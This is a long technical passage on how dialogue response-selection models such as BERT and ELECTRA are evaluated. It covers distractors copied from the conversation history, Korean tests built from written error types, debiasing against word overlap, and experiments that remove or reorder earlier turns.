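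Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their models' scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies written mostly by chatbots. Training on human-written distractors had raised BERT's accuracy on the adversarial test from 77.8% to 91.2%, but it raised the correlation with the ratings only from 0.30 to 0.35. Keyword-guided distractors did slightly better, at 0.38. The researchers suggest that people asked to write wrong replies seldom make the mistakes that chatbots make, such as speaking for the wrong person. In their example, a job applicant who is asked about a starting salary offers to pay extra for overtime.

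## Earlier lines of the conversation as distractors

The earlier lines of a conversation are already on topic, so a test can reuse them as distractors without searching for candidates or having someone write them. In the example, candidate E presents Ana's suggestion about the Thai restaurant as Ben's next message. Whang and colleagues used earlier lines as distractors to test models that had scored well on the Ubuntu corpus.

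### The copied-line test

They trained the models in the usual way, on true responses and random ones. For each test example, they replaced one of the nine random distractors with a random line from the conversation history. The line also stayed in the history, because a model might need it to choose the right response.

The table gives R10@1 on the ordinary Ubuntu test and on the copied-line test. A plus sign marks a model with extra pretraining on the Ubuntu chats. The last two columns give results for the same models trained with three added tasks, described below.

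| Model | Ordinary test | Copied-line test | Ordinary test, added tasks | Copied-line test, added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.820 | 0.199 | 0.843 | 0.310 |
| BERT+ | 0.862 | 0.203 | 0.875 | 0.363 |
| ELECTRA | 0.826 | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.397 |
| ELECTRA+ | 0.861 | 0.329 | 0.875 | 0.437 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.259 | 0.862 | 0.377 |

Changing one of the nine distractors lowered the four ordinary models' scores by an average of 58 points. BERT then scored 0.199, about twice the score of random guessing.

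### Where the true response ended up

BERT's MRR on the copied-line test was 0.561, far above the 0.29 expected from guessing. BERT ranked the true response first in 19.9% of items. If it had ranked the true response second in all the others, its MRR would have been 0.199 + 0.801/2, or about 0.60. The actual MRR is slightly lower, which means the true response was second in most items and third or lower in between about 10% (if it was always last in those cases) and 23% (if it was always third).

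BERT's scoring method gives a second estimate. BERT rates each candidate separately, so a new distractor cannot change the scores of the other nine. If BERT got an item right on the ordinary test and wrong on the copied-line test, the copied line must have outscored the true response, and none of the random distractors did. This happened in at least 62% of all items (0.820 − 0.199). BERT therefore still rejected the random distractors about as well as before, but often failed to reject the copied line, which shared the conversation's topic.

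A model that selected responses only by topic, and identified topics perfectly, would narrow the candidates to the true response and the copied line and be right half the time. All four ordinary models did worse than that, so they must have tended to score the copied line higher. This is probably because every word of the copied line is also in the history, whereas a real next message usually adds something new.

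To reject the copied line, a model has to detect that someone has already said it and that the conversation has moved on. Ana's suggestion made sense two turns ago, but in her latest question she assumes that Ben accepted it. A model that ranks the suggestion first is scoring candidates by how closely they relate to the history, with little weight on the order of events.

BERT's errors look more like those of a model that matches candidates to words and subjects from anywhere in the history than those of a model that relies on the final turn. The histories average about ten turns and the copied line came from a random place in them, so only about one copied line in ten was the final turn. A model that used only the final turn would often have had little reason to favor a line from much earlier. Whang and colleagues did not break down the errors by the position of the copied line, which would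 have helped to distinguish between these two explanations.

### BERT's pretraining

Whang and colleagues attribute part of BERT's preference to its pretraining, which includes next-sentence prediction as one of two tasks. In this task, the model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second follows the first or, as in half of all cases, comes from a random place in the collection (*Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, 2020).

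BERT's next-sentence prediction is almost the same task as training on the Ubuntu corpus with random distractors, and a model can do it by comparing topics. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) objects that the task "conflates topic prediction and coherence prediction", and that topic is easier to learn. *ALBERT* (2019), which introduces a variant of BERT, replaces the task with one in which both passages always come from the same place and the model must predict whether they are in the right order. It reports that this task is harder to learn and more useful for some later tasks.

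The results for the plus-sign models fit this explanation. Extra pretraining on the Ubuntu chats, which included more next-sentence prediction, raised BERT's score by 4 points on the ordinary test but by less than half a point on the copied-line test. ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot replaced words and has no next-sentence task, did about as well as BERT on the ordinary test and 10 points better on the copied-line test.

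Whang and colleagues also suggest that training ELECTRA to spot replaced words makes it better at representing words in context. Their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of leaving out next-sentence prediction, since the two models differ in both respects.

Next-sentence prediction can't be the only cause of the preference for copied lines. ELECTRA wasn't trained on that task, yet it ranked the copied line above the correct response in nearly two thirds of the items it would otherwise have solved. Training on random distractors seems to produce the preference by itself. Whang and colleagues report that the ordinary models tended to get worse on the copied-line test as they trained longer on the Ubuntu data.

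### Three added training tasks

To teach models about the order of turns, Whang and colleagues added three training tasks. A program builds each one from five consecutive turns of a dialogue, so nobody has to label anything. The model trains on all three alongside ordinary response selection, with equal weight.

1. **Insert a turn.** The program takes one turn out, and the model must say which of the five possible places it came from. "Two thousand dollars", for example, belongs right after the question about the price of the bus tour.
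2. **Find the foreign turn.** The program adds a turn from another dialogue, and the model must find it. In the illustration, it is a request for advice on local dishes.
3. **Find the preceding turn.** The program shuffles all the turns except the last, and the model must find the one that came just before the last. If the last turn says that the price covers admission tickets "as well", the preceding turn is the question about whether it covers hotels and meals.

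The tasks raised the average score on the copied-line test by 12 points, from 0.259 to 0.377, and on the ordinary test by 2 points. The larger gain is good evidence that the models learned something about sequence. None of the tasks includes a line that appears twice, so the models can't have learned a rule such as "reject anything already in the history". Unlike the ordinary models, the models trained on these tasks also tended to improve on the copied-line test as training went on.

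The improvement is modest. The best model, ELECTRA+ with the added tasks, scored 0.437 on the copied-line test and 0.875 on the ordinary one. So on items it would otherwise have solved, it chose the true response over the line copied from earlier in the conversation only about half the time.

Of the three tasks, finding the turn from another dialogue helped most, raising ELECTRA's R10@1 from 0.826 to 0.848. Insertion alone raised it to 0.836, the preceding-turn task alone to 0.834, and all three together to 0.854. Whang and colleagues measured these separate gains only on the ordinary test, where the distractors are turns from other dialogues, so the first task is direct practice at rejecting them. The other two tasks depend on order and might matter more on the copied-line test, but there are no separate figures for it.

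The tasks also appear to improve response selection somewhat outside the Ubuntu chats. On Douban, where people labeled the candidates, P@1 rose from 0.463 to 0.499 for BERT+. On a new collection of Korean social-media conversations, it rose from 0.555 to 0.606 for BERT.

### Is a repeated line always wrong?

Whang and colleagues chose the copied lines at random and nobody checked them, so some were probably acceptable replies. Someone in a support channel may repeat a question if nobody answers, and a short line such as "ok" or "thanks" can fit in several places.

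False negatives of this kind can't explain the scores, however. If every copied line were as good a reply as the true response, a model with perfect judgment would have to guess between the two and would still score 50%. BERT scored 20%. To explain that, the copied lines would have to be better replies than the real ones in most items, which is hard to believe, especially as many of them are the other speaker's words. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021, *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*) used a Korean test for which people wrote the repeated lines as wrong replies and experts reviewed them. BERT scored the right reply above the repeated one in only 12.9% of pairs.

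Occasional repetition affects what a model should learn from random distractors. By the log-odds formula, the best possible classifier gives high scores to replies that are much more common after this history than elsewhere. People occasionally repeat a suggestion to confirm a plan, so Ana's line about the Thai restaurant could be ten times as likely at this point in the conversation as Ben's real answer. If the two lines are equally rare overall, the classifier scores Ana's line higher.

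A model could therefore fail the copied-line test because it had learned its training task well. That would also explain why longer training made the ordinary models worse. If so, the main fault is in the random distractors, because training with them never penalizes a model for choosing a line from the same conversation.

### Unfamiliar distractors

None of the models had seen a copied line labeled "wrong" during training, so testing them on one is arguably unfair if the question is what BERT could learn. Lee and colleagues more than doubled a model's score on a similar PersonaChat test by training it on distractors generated by GPT-3.

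A model's lack of training on earlier lines as distractors matters much less if the question is what a high Ubuntu score means. A person who could choose the next message in a support chat would not need practice to see that a line from four turns ago is the wrong choice. If a model needs training to do the same, its high score came at least partly from something other than following the conversation.

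Retraining a model with copied lines as distractors would also make the test nearly useless. The model could learn to reject any candidate that already appears in the history, which takes only string matching, and score well without understanding the dialogue any better.

The same weakness shows up with distractors that are not copies. *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning* gives an example from the Taobao shopping chats, where a customer asks about the difference between non-woven fabric and pure cotton. A model trained on random distractors correctly rejected a message about checking the shipping address but accepted "Non-woven clothes are out of stock now", which repeats the customer's words without answering the question.

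### An earlier test with borrowed words

Whang and colleagues based their test partly on one that Yuan and colleagues published in 2019. According to Han and colleagues, Yuan's group made wrong candidates automatically by copying words from the conversation history, and the model gave its highest score to a wrong response that shared many words with the conversation.

A candidate with words copied into it may read oddly, so a model that accepts it is using neither the sense of the reply nor its style. An earlier line copied whole, by contrast, reads naturally and was fitting when it was first said, so a model can reject it only by using its place in the conversation.

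Yuan and colleagues argued that long histories contain a lot of noise, so their network first selects the relevant turns and discards the rest. This should reduce accidental word matches, but it would probably do little against a distractor copied from a turn the network keeps.

### Newer language models

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, ran a similar check on chat models that judge dialogue. They replaced good replies with a line from another dialogue or from the history of the same one, and counted how often each judge rated the original more than 0.3 higher than the replacement. PaLM 2, a Google model, did so in 62% of cases and ChatGPT in 39%. The five openly available models ranged from 4% to 43%.

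These figures mix copied lines with random ones, so they do not show how the judges handled copied lines alone. A judge can also fail this test while rating the original higher, if the gap in ratings is too small. The proprietary models rated on a scale from 1 to 5 and the open ones gave a probability, so the same margin may not be equally strict for both.

In another test, they took 40 conversations with a chatbot and had ChatGPT rewrite the chatbot's side of each one five times, so that it kept repeating parts of what the user had said. The judges then rated how engaging each conversation was. ChatGPT lowered its score by more than the set margin of 0.1 for only 9% of the rewritten conversations, while Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, did so for 44.5%.

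All of these models are old. Newer ones can still be misled by irrelevant earlier lines, although much less often than BERT was. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two speech language models on histories with one relevant line and one irrelevant one. In one history, a speaker says that her backpack is orange and her suitcase is purple, and the question asks the color of one of them. One model chose the option named in the irrelevant line on 15% of the inputs and the other on 5%, although both could answer such questions correctly from the relevant line alone. This was question answering, where the task makes clear which line matters.

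The choice of distractors still affects scores. *DialToM* (2026), a test of forecasting how a conversation will develop, compared 13 models' scores with easy and hard distractors in three kinds of dialogue. All 39 differences were statistically significant, and most were large. They were smallest in the persuasion dialogues, where the possible continuations differ more in topic.

A current model's performance on the copied-line test probably depends on how it scores the candidates. If it sees the whole list in one prompt, it can rule out the candidate that is already in the history. If it ranks candidates by log-probability, the copied line has an advantage, because text that has just appeared in the prompt is easy to predict word by word.

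## Seven kinds of on-topic error in a Korean test

A line copied from the history is only one kind of on-topic but wrong reply. Han and colleagues reviewed the incorrect replies in the log of a working Korean chat service, sorted the frequent ones into seven types, and had people write test cases for each.

### The seven types

Five annotators wrote 200 short dialogues, each with two correct replies and any number of wrong ones, and experts reviewed the results. Each test case pairs one correct reply with one wrong reply, and a model passes if it scores the correct one higher. Every wrong reply is paired once with each of the two correct replies, so the 2,220 cases contain 1,110 different wrong replies.

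| Type | Cases | Conversation | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 400 | A says she is hungry, and B asks what she wants to eat. | "I'm hungry" |
| Negation | 454 | A tells B to wrap up because it is freezing cold. | "Yes, indeed. It's not that cold today." |
| Tense | 158 | B has seen the film *Joker*, and A says she should watch it. | "You really enjoyed it." |
| Subject-object | 374 | A loves the band BTS because the songs are great. | "Thanks", as if for a compliment |
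| Lexical contradiction | 254 | A says it is freezing cold today. | "Yes, indeed. It's way too hot out today." |
| Interrogative word | 236 | A saw Jennie today and tells B that she looks pretty. | "Who's so pretty?" |
| Topic | 344 | A tells B that the weather is sunny and warm. | "Bring your umbrella with you." |

The annotators wrote three types of wrong reply by editing a correct one. For negation they added or removed a Korean negative marker, for tense they changed the ending that marks past or future, and for lexical contradiction they swapped a key word for its opposite. These replies keep the subject and most of the words of the correct ones. The name of the "topic" type is a little misleading, since an umbrella belongs to the topic of weather and is wrong only because the day is sunny.

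The final turn is enough to reject the negation, tense, lexical contradiction and topic errors. Rejecting "Thanks" and "Who's so pretty?" requires the earlier turns, because Korean speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence. A's final turn is literally "Looks so pretty", and someone who had heard nothing else might well ask who. The histories average 2.9 turns, so the test mostly measures whether a model understands a short exchange precisely.

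### Three tests of one model

Han and colleagues trained BERT in the usual way, on 500,000 pairs, half with true responses and half with random ones. They then tested it in three ways. The ordinary test has one true response and nine random distractors. The second uses the written errors.

The third test imitates a live service, with candidates found by search as on Douban. The researchers took histories from their test dialogues and the service log. For each history, they found the ten closest replies with a model that turns histories and replies into separate vectors. Three annotators judged every reply, and the majority decided its label. This gave 549 lists of ten replies.

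The table shows the percentage of items for which the model's first choice was acceptable, averaged over ten training runs. "Added tasks" are the training tasks of Whang and colleagues.

| | Random distractors | Written errors | Retrieved candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 10 | 50 | about 44 |
| BERT | 86.4 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| BERT with debiasing | 85.4 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| BERT with added tasks | 87.5 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
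| BERT with both | 87.0 | 47.2 | 40.4 |

BERT scored 39.4% on the written errors. A model that could not detect any of the errors, and had no other reason to prefer one reply, would score about 50%, so BERT must have favored the wrong replies. The 2,220 cases come from 200 dialogues, so they are not independent, but even if all the cases from one dialogue succeeded or failed together, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, about a third of the 10.6-point shortfall.

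Han and colleagues do not give a chance level for the retrieved candidates, but by their count the average list has 4.4 acceptable replies and 5.6 wrong ones. Picking at random would therefore be right 44% of the time, more often than any of the four versions of the model. With 549 lists the standard error is about 2 points, so the best version may be level with guessing, but plain BERT is clearly below it. For each model, the researchers also kept the training checkpoint that did best on this same test, which can only have raised the scores.

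This is surprising, because models do not usually score below chance on candidates found by search. On Douban, the best models' first choice was acceptable about half the time, against 18% for guessing. Generic responses may explain the result. In casual chat, many of the acceptable replies are probably like "really?" or "that's nice". Training on random distractors favors specific replies over these, so BERT may have passed over them and chosen on-topic replies that get the facts backwards. Han and colleagues did not sort the errors on this test by type, so this explanation is untested.

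The search step may make things worse. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested document-search models that, like the Korean search model, compare separate vectors. For each of 250 questions, the models compared a passage with the answer buried among unrelated sentences and a passage that repeated the name in the question but did not contain the answer. Even the best models preferred the passage with the answer in fewer than 10% of cases. If the Korean search model has the same bias, its lists will be full of lines that echo the history, and BERT, which has a similar bias, will then have to choose among them.

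### Training a model on what word overlap cannot explain

Han and colleagues suspected that BERT relied too much on shared keywords and topics. Of the several debiasing methods they tried, the two-model method from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) worked best.

The first model is tiny and uses only word overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The program compares the reply with the whole history and with the final turn. It makes each comparison twice, once with BERT's word pieces and once with the units that a Korean grammar analyzer finds, so the model gets four numbers. The researchers train it to predict from these whether a reply is true or random, and then freeze it.

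The main model is an ordinary BERT. During its training, the program combines its prediction with the tiny model's and penalizes errors in the combination. Write s(y) for the probability that the tiny model gives to label y, and m(y) for the main model's probability, where y is 1 for a true response and 0 for a wrong one. The loss for an example with the correct label y is

Loss = −log [ s(y)·m(y) / (s(0)·m(0) + s(1)·m(1)) ].

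If word overlap already gives the right answer, the combination is right whatever the main model does, so the main model learns little from the example. Suppose the tiny model is 95% sure that a reply is true because it shares many words with the history, and the main model is undecided. The training signal to the main model is then a tenth as strong as in ordinary training if the reply is true, and almost twice as strong if it is wrong.

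At test time, only the main model scores the candidates. The two models' log-odds have to add up to log [p(r|c)/p(r)], so a perfectly trained main model outputs that value minus whatever word overlap predicts. It therefore gives a lower score to every reply that shares many words with the history, including good ones. When the distractors are random, shared words are real evidence that a reply is correct, which is probably why debiasing lowered BERT's score by a point on the ordinary test.

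### Which errors improved

Debiasing and the added tasks together raised BERT's score on the written errors from 39.4% to 47.2%. The table gives the scores for each type of error, in percent.

| Type | BERT | With debiasing | With added tasks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 12.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 40.0 |
| Negation | 36.1 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 38.5 |
| Tense | 41.8 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
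| Subject-object | 55.0 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| Lexical contradiction | 41.1 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| Interrogative word | 46.1 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 45.9 |
| Topic | 50.7 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 52.8 |

Repetition makes up only 18% of the cases but accounts for 4.9 of the 7.8 points gained by the combined method. Without those cases, BERT would average 45.2% and the combined method 48.8%, so performance on the other six types together remains slightly below chance even with both additions.

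Scores on questions about something already said did not improve. Han and colleagues think this type is hard because the model has to keep track of who, what, when, where, why and how across the conversation. The combined method raised scores on negation, lexical contradiction and topic by only about two points each, and the added tasks alone made BERT slightly worse on negation.

The score on the subject-object type rose by nine points, mostly because of the added tasks. These tasks teach a model where each turn belongs in a dialogue, which plausibly helps it work out who is speaking about whom. The subject-object type is also the only one on which any version of the model scored well above 50%.

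Gains on the written errors did not carry over evenly to the retrieved candidates in the live-service test. Debiasing alone added 4.1 points on the written errors but only 0.3 on the live-service test, less than the variation between training runs. The added tasks improved the scores by 3.5 and 2.6 points. Han and colleagues take their results as evidence that robustness to these errors matters in a real service. They may be right, since the combined method did best on both tests, but four versions of one model are too few to establish it.

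### Is word overlap the whole cause?

Shared words are probably not the only reason for BERT's mistakes, since a method that discounts them would otherwise have fixed more. It worked best on repetition, where the wrong reply consists entirely of words from the history. The umbrella shares no important word with a remark about sunshine, but BERT has learned to associate the two because they turn up in the same conversations. The method relies on a tiny model that counts shared words, which can't detect this association, so the main model isn't trained to unlearn it.

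A tiny model that recognizes topic better is an obvious next step, and He and colleagues tried something like it on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One of their tiny models used the sum of the word vectors in each sentence. They warn that such a model also captures useful information, which the main model may then discard. The danger is greater in response selection, because recognizing the topic solves most items with random distractors, so subtracting it would leave the main model little to learn from the training data.

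The training data are a more basic limit on debiasing than the choice of tiny model. Debiasing gave He and colleagues much larger gains than it gave Han and colleagues. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words but do not follow from each other, debiasing with overlap features raised BERT's F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, from 7.8 to 70.9 out of 100. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. A model using only the overlap features got just 65.4% of the ordinary test right, so the training data presumably also held many examples that overlap could not explain, and debiasing made the main model concentrate on them.

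He and colleagues also planted the answer in the training sentences. When up to 90% of the sentences contained the correct answer, debiased models lost at most about 5 points. When all of them did, the tiny model was always right, so the main model got no training signal and its answers were random. He and colleagues conclude that researchers need new data in such a case.

Random distractors come close to that case. A random turn from another dialogue hardly ever repeats the history, and it never contains a contradiction such as agreeing that it is cold and then denying it. Debiasing can weaken BERT's preference for replies that overlap with the history, but it can't teach BERT what makes one of them wrong. The scores fit this account. Removing a false preference should raise a model's score from below 50% to about 50%, and most of the error types that started low rose but stayed below 50%.

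The tiny model's own score on the written errors would help to settle how much word overlap matters, but Han and colleagues did not report it. They also did not report whether the wrong replies share more words with the history than the correct ones do. If the tiny model also scored far below 50% on negation, overlap would explain much of BERT's failure there. If it scored about 50%, something else must be making BERT choose the wrong replies.

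### Later results

Later Korean work has not always kept the harder distractors. Jang, Lee and Yu (2024), in *KoDialogBench*, built seven response selection tests with four random distractors each. The best language model they tried, with 13 billion parameters, averaged 42.3%, compared with 20% for guessing and 90.4% for native speakers. A model trained to reject random distractors can do well, as BERT's 86.4% shows. Jang and colleagues instead ranked replies by the probability that the model would write them, which overrates common phrases, and most of their models had seen little Korean. These tests don't measure whether a model can tell "it's cold" from "it's not that cold".

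*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) gives newer evidence on negation, from document search. It uses pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with two questions per pair, one for each document. A system must get both questions right to get credit for a pair, so guessing scores 25%. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and scores zero. BERT-sized models that encode question and document separately scored between 6.5% and 11.1%. GPT-4o, shown both documents in one prompt, scored 70.1%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 77.3%. People score 100%. GPT-4o and o3-mini are old by now, and current models probably do better.

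Training on examples of the error helped much more than Han and colleagues' debiasing did. MonoT5, a mid-sized model that reads the question and document together, as BERT reads the history and reply, went from 34.9% to 71.3% after training on such pairs. It also improved on a second test, with questions such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The other three kinds of model van den Elsen and colleagues trained got better at the pairs but not at these questions. But MonoT5 also became worse at ordinary search. Choosing the training checkpoint by its average score on search and negation recovered part of that loss without lowering the negation score.

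## Removing and reordering the earlier turns

Besides using word overlap and topic as shortcuts, a dialogue model could respond mainly to the final turn and make little use of earlier ones. One way to test for this is to damage the history and see how much the model's output changes. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, damaged it in ten ways on four collections of dialogues. Their models were small and wrote replies instead of selecting them, so the results bear only indirectly on response selection.

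### Ten ways to damage a history

The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the true response a higher probability. A model that gave every word of the response a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. If a model uses some part of the history, damaging that part should raise the perplexity.

Five of the changes affected whole turns: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, dropping the last, and keeping only the last. The other five affected the words within every turn: shuffling them, reversing their order, and dropping all nouns, all verbs, or a random 30% of the words.

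The study compared three kinds of model. A plain LSTM compresses the whole history into a fixed-size state before it starts writing. An LSTM with attention can also use individual words of the history as it writes. A transformer, the design behind BERT and today's language models, uses attention throughout. The one in this study had two layers, compared with 12 in the standard BERT. The table shows each model's ordinary perplexity and how much some of the changes raised it.

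| Model | Ordinary perplexity | First turn dropped | Final turn dropped | Only final turn kept | Turns shuffled | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DailyDialog** | | | | | | |
| LSTM | 32.90 | 0.13 | 5.08 | 1.70 | 3.35 | 3.37 |
| LSTM with attention | 29.65 | 0.32 | 4.84 | 4.76 | 2.54 | 2.82 |
| Transformer | 28.73 | 0.27 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| **MutualFriends** | | | | | | |
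| LSTM | 14.17 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| LSTM with attention | 10.60 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 32.13 | 1.24 | 2.35 |
| Transformer | 10.63 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 20.11 | 1.06 | 0.07 |

On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the plain LSTM's performance dropped three times as much without the final turn as without all the earlier ones. The transformer's performance dropped more without the earlier turns (3.28) than without the final one (2.43), so the claim that dialogue models rely on the final turn was not true of every design even in 2019.

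Shuffling the words inside every turn raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.15, while dropping all the nouns raised it by 2.60. Sankar and colleagues suggest that the transformer represented the history as little more than a bag of words. Word order also made no difference to the LSTM with attention in one of their examples, in which a shop assistant shows a customer some handmade clothes and the model replies "How much is it?" whether or not the words in the history are shuffled.

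The LSTMs were more sensitive to the order of turns than the transformers. On PersonaChat, reversing the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 13.11 and the transformer's by 1.41. Sankar and colleagues take this as a sign that recurrent models may capture the course of a conversation better. A simpler explanation is that an LSTM retains its most recent input best, and reversing the turns puts the opening line last.

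Most of the rises look small, but perplexity averages over all the words of a reply, and many of those words are easy to predict from the ones just before them. The largest rise on DailyDialog, from 32.90 to 37.98, would result if one word in a ten-word reply became about four times less likely, and that word could be the one that decides whether the reply fits. The ranking of candidates depends on how much more likely each becomes after this history, so a small change in perplexity could still change which candidate ranks first.

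### Lost information and unfamiliar input

In MutualFriends, two people who each have a list of friends work out which friend they share by comparing the friends' attributes. Each message narrows the search, and the final turn alone gives little information about how far the search has progressed. Keeping only that turn raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.63 to 30.74.

Lost information probably explains only a small part of the 20-point increase. The plain LSTM had a perplexity of 15.61 when given the same final turns, and a transformer trained only on final turns could presumably match it. If so, at most 5 of the 20 points come from the missing turns, and at least 15 come from giving the model a kind of input absent from its training data. Hooker and colleagues found the same problem when they blanked out parts of photographs.

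The plain LSTM's perplexity worsened by only 1.44 points on MutualFriends because the earlier turns had helped it little. Even with complete histories, its perplexity was 3.6 points worse than that of the LSTM with attention.

Results like these are easy to misread because they run together three questions that need different tests:

- Do the data need the earlier turns? To find out, train a new model on final turns only and compare it with one trained on complete histories.
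- Does a particular model use the earlier turns? To find out, change the histories given to a finished model. Sankar and colleagues did this, as did Cui and colleagues when they removed or shuffled MuTual's histories.
- Does the model give the final turn too much weight? Removing turns cannot settle this, because the final turn usually deserves the most weight. The test needs items in which the final turn makes a wrong candidate look good and an earlier turn rules it out. In the example of Ana and Ben, candidate F is such a distractor, since it answers Ana's question well and conflicts only with Ben's first message.

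A small rise in perplexity is better evidence than a large one about whether a model uses the conversation. If shuffling the words barely changes the output, the model can hardly be using their order, whereas a large rise may only mean that the input was strange.

Training can make a model more sensitive to the conversation history. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, rewarded a model for each reply according to how much less likely the reply became when they damaged the history. After this training, damaging the history raised perplexity on DailyDialog by 3.69 on average, compared with 2.71 after ordinary training. This is weak evidence that the model followed conversations better, because the standard deviations over five runs were above 1 and the test used the same kinds of damage as the training.

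Zhou and colleagues also describe a case in which the final turn gets too much weight. To avoid generic responses, a model can write several replies and rerank them, partly by how easily one could guess the final turn from each reply. After the question "What have you done with him in the bar last night?", the top-ranked reply was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night," ahead of the more natural "Nothing at all." Repeating the question's words is the easiest way to score well under this rule.

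### Selection models built around the final turn

Designers of selection models have mostly assumed that the final turn deserves special treatment. They have given it a privileged place in the network in several ways:

- DL2R, which Yan and colleagues built in 2016, picks some of the earlier turns and joins them to the final turn to make a new, fuller query.
- DUA, the network in *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation*, attaches a representation of the final turn to every other turn and to the candidate. An attention step then picks out the important words of each combined text before the network compares the turns with the candidate.
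- TripleNet, by Ma, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *TripleNet*, takes the final turn as a third input beside the history and the candidate, and compares each of the three with the other two. The final turn also stays in the history.
- MSN, the 2019 network by Yuan and colleagues that discards irrelevant turns, uses the final turn to decide which ones to keep.

The table compares them with three networks that treat all turns alike. DAM is a 2018 network that compares the candidate with each turn using several layers of attention.

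| Network | Special use of the final turn | Ubuntu R10@1 | Douban P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 0.638 | 0.320 |
| DL2R | Joined to selected earlier turns | 0.626 | 0.330 |
| SMN | None | 0.726 | 0.397 |
| DUA | Attached to every other turn | 0.752 | 0.421 |
| DAM | None | 0.767 | 0.427 |
| TripleNet | Separate input | 0.790 | 0.447 |
| MSN | Guide for discarding turns | 0.800 | 0.470 |

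Scores rose as the designs gave the final turn a larger role, but the networks also differ in many other ways, and DAM beat DUA on Ubuntu without giving the final turn a special role. Ma and colleagues isolated the effect by removing every part of TripleNet that handled the final turn separately, which lowered R10@1 on Ubuntu from 0.790 to 0.774. The score fell more when they removed only the comparison between the candidate and the whole history (2.1 points) than when they removed only the comparison between the candidate and the final turn (0.5 points).

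Feng, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Represent Context Better?*, ran a cleaner comparison. They added a layer in front of SMN, DAM and MSN that combines each turn with information from other turns before the network compares that turn with the candidate. The versions of the layer differ in where that information comes from. The table gives R10@1 on Ubuntu.

| Source of the added information | SMN | DAM | MSN |
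|---|---|---|---|
| No extra layer | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.800 |
| All turns in sequence, passed along in both directions | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| The turns just before and after | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.804 |
| The final turn, mixed in word by word | 0.780 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| The final turn, as one weight for each turn | 0.768 | 0.787 | 0.807 |
| All four | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.811 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that guidance from the final turn works best. A layer with this guidance scored highest for all three networks, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points over the best layer that gives the final turn no special role. With 50,000 test items, the standard error of each score is about 0.2 points. For SMN, one of the two final-turn layers was also the weakest of the four. Most of SMN's gain came from letting the turns exchange information, regardless of which turns did so.

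They also checked 100 Douban conversations by hand and found that the final turn changed the subject in six. Earlier turns therefore usually remain relevant to the topic, which is a reason to keep them. It also means that a model can pass a test with random distractors by using almost any earlier turn.

### How much selection models lose without each turn

Ma and colleagues measured how much each turn contributed to TripleNet's performance on Ubuntu. They used the version that treats all turns alike, removed one turn position at a time from both the training and test data, and retrained the network each time. Removing the final turn lowered R10@1 by more than 6 points, far more than removing any other. The two turns before it also mattered, while removing any one position from the first to about the ninth had little effect.

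Because the network was retrained after each removal, unfamiliar input does not distort these figures, and they come close to showing how much each turn is needed to select the right response in this dataset. But they understate the value of the early turns for two reasons. When several turns repeat the same information, such as the name of the program under discussion, removing one turn leaves that information in the others. The final turn also always occupies the twelfth position, so in a dialogue of five turns the first seven positions are empty and removing them changes nothing.

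Without ever seeing the message that the response answers, the network still picked the true response from ten candidates about 71% of the time. This was a little over 6 points below its original 77.4%, and nearly as often as SMN did with the complete history. When the distractors are random, the earlier turns show the topic, which is usually enough to identify the true response.

Wu and colleagues came closest to the reverse experiment when they tested a simpler network with only the final turn and five keywords. Its R10@1 on Ubuntu was 0.368. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but the gap is wide. On Ubuntu, the final turn is the most valuable single turn, but all the other turns together are much more valuable.

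The same cut mattered much less on Douban, where every candidate is already roughly on topic. The network kept about four fifths of its gain over guessing in P@1, compared with about half in R10@1 on Ubuntu.

Models also have to cut histories that are too long for them, and most keep the end. *Sequential Attention-based Network for Noetic End-to-End Response Selection* (2019) reports that MRR fell from 0.640 to 0.617 on a competition version of the Ubuntu task when the network kept the beginning instead. The researchers had removed another useful component at the same time, so keeping the beginning probably accounts for less than the full drop of 0.023. The change affected only histories that exceeded the limit, so the average loss understates its effect on them.

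### When the needed turn is further back

The final turn is sometimes nearly useless for choosing a reply. *Dialogue History Matters! Personalized Response Selection in Multi-turn Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes an Ubuntu chat in which one user asks how to add shortcuts to a menu. The other lists some desktop environments, including xfce4, and says the first user's choice, GNOME, runs slowly on an old laptop. The final turn is "umm yup what do you suggest then?", and the true response recommends xfce4. The only earlier mention of xfce4 is three turns before the final one.

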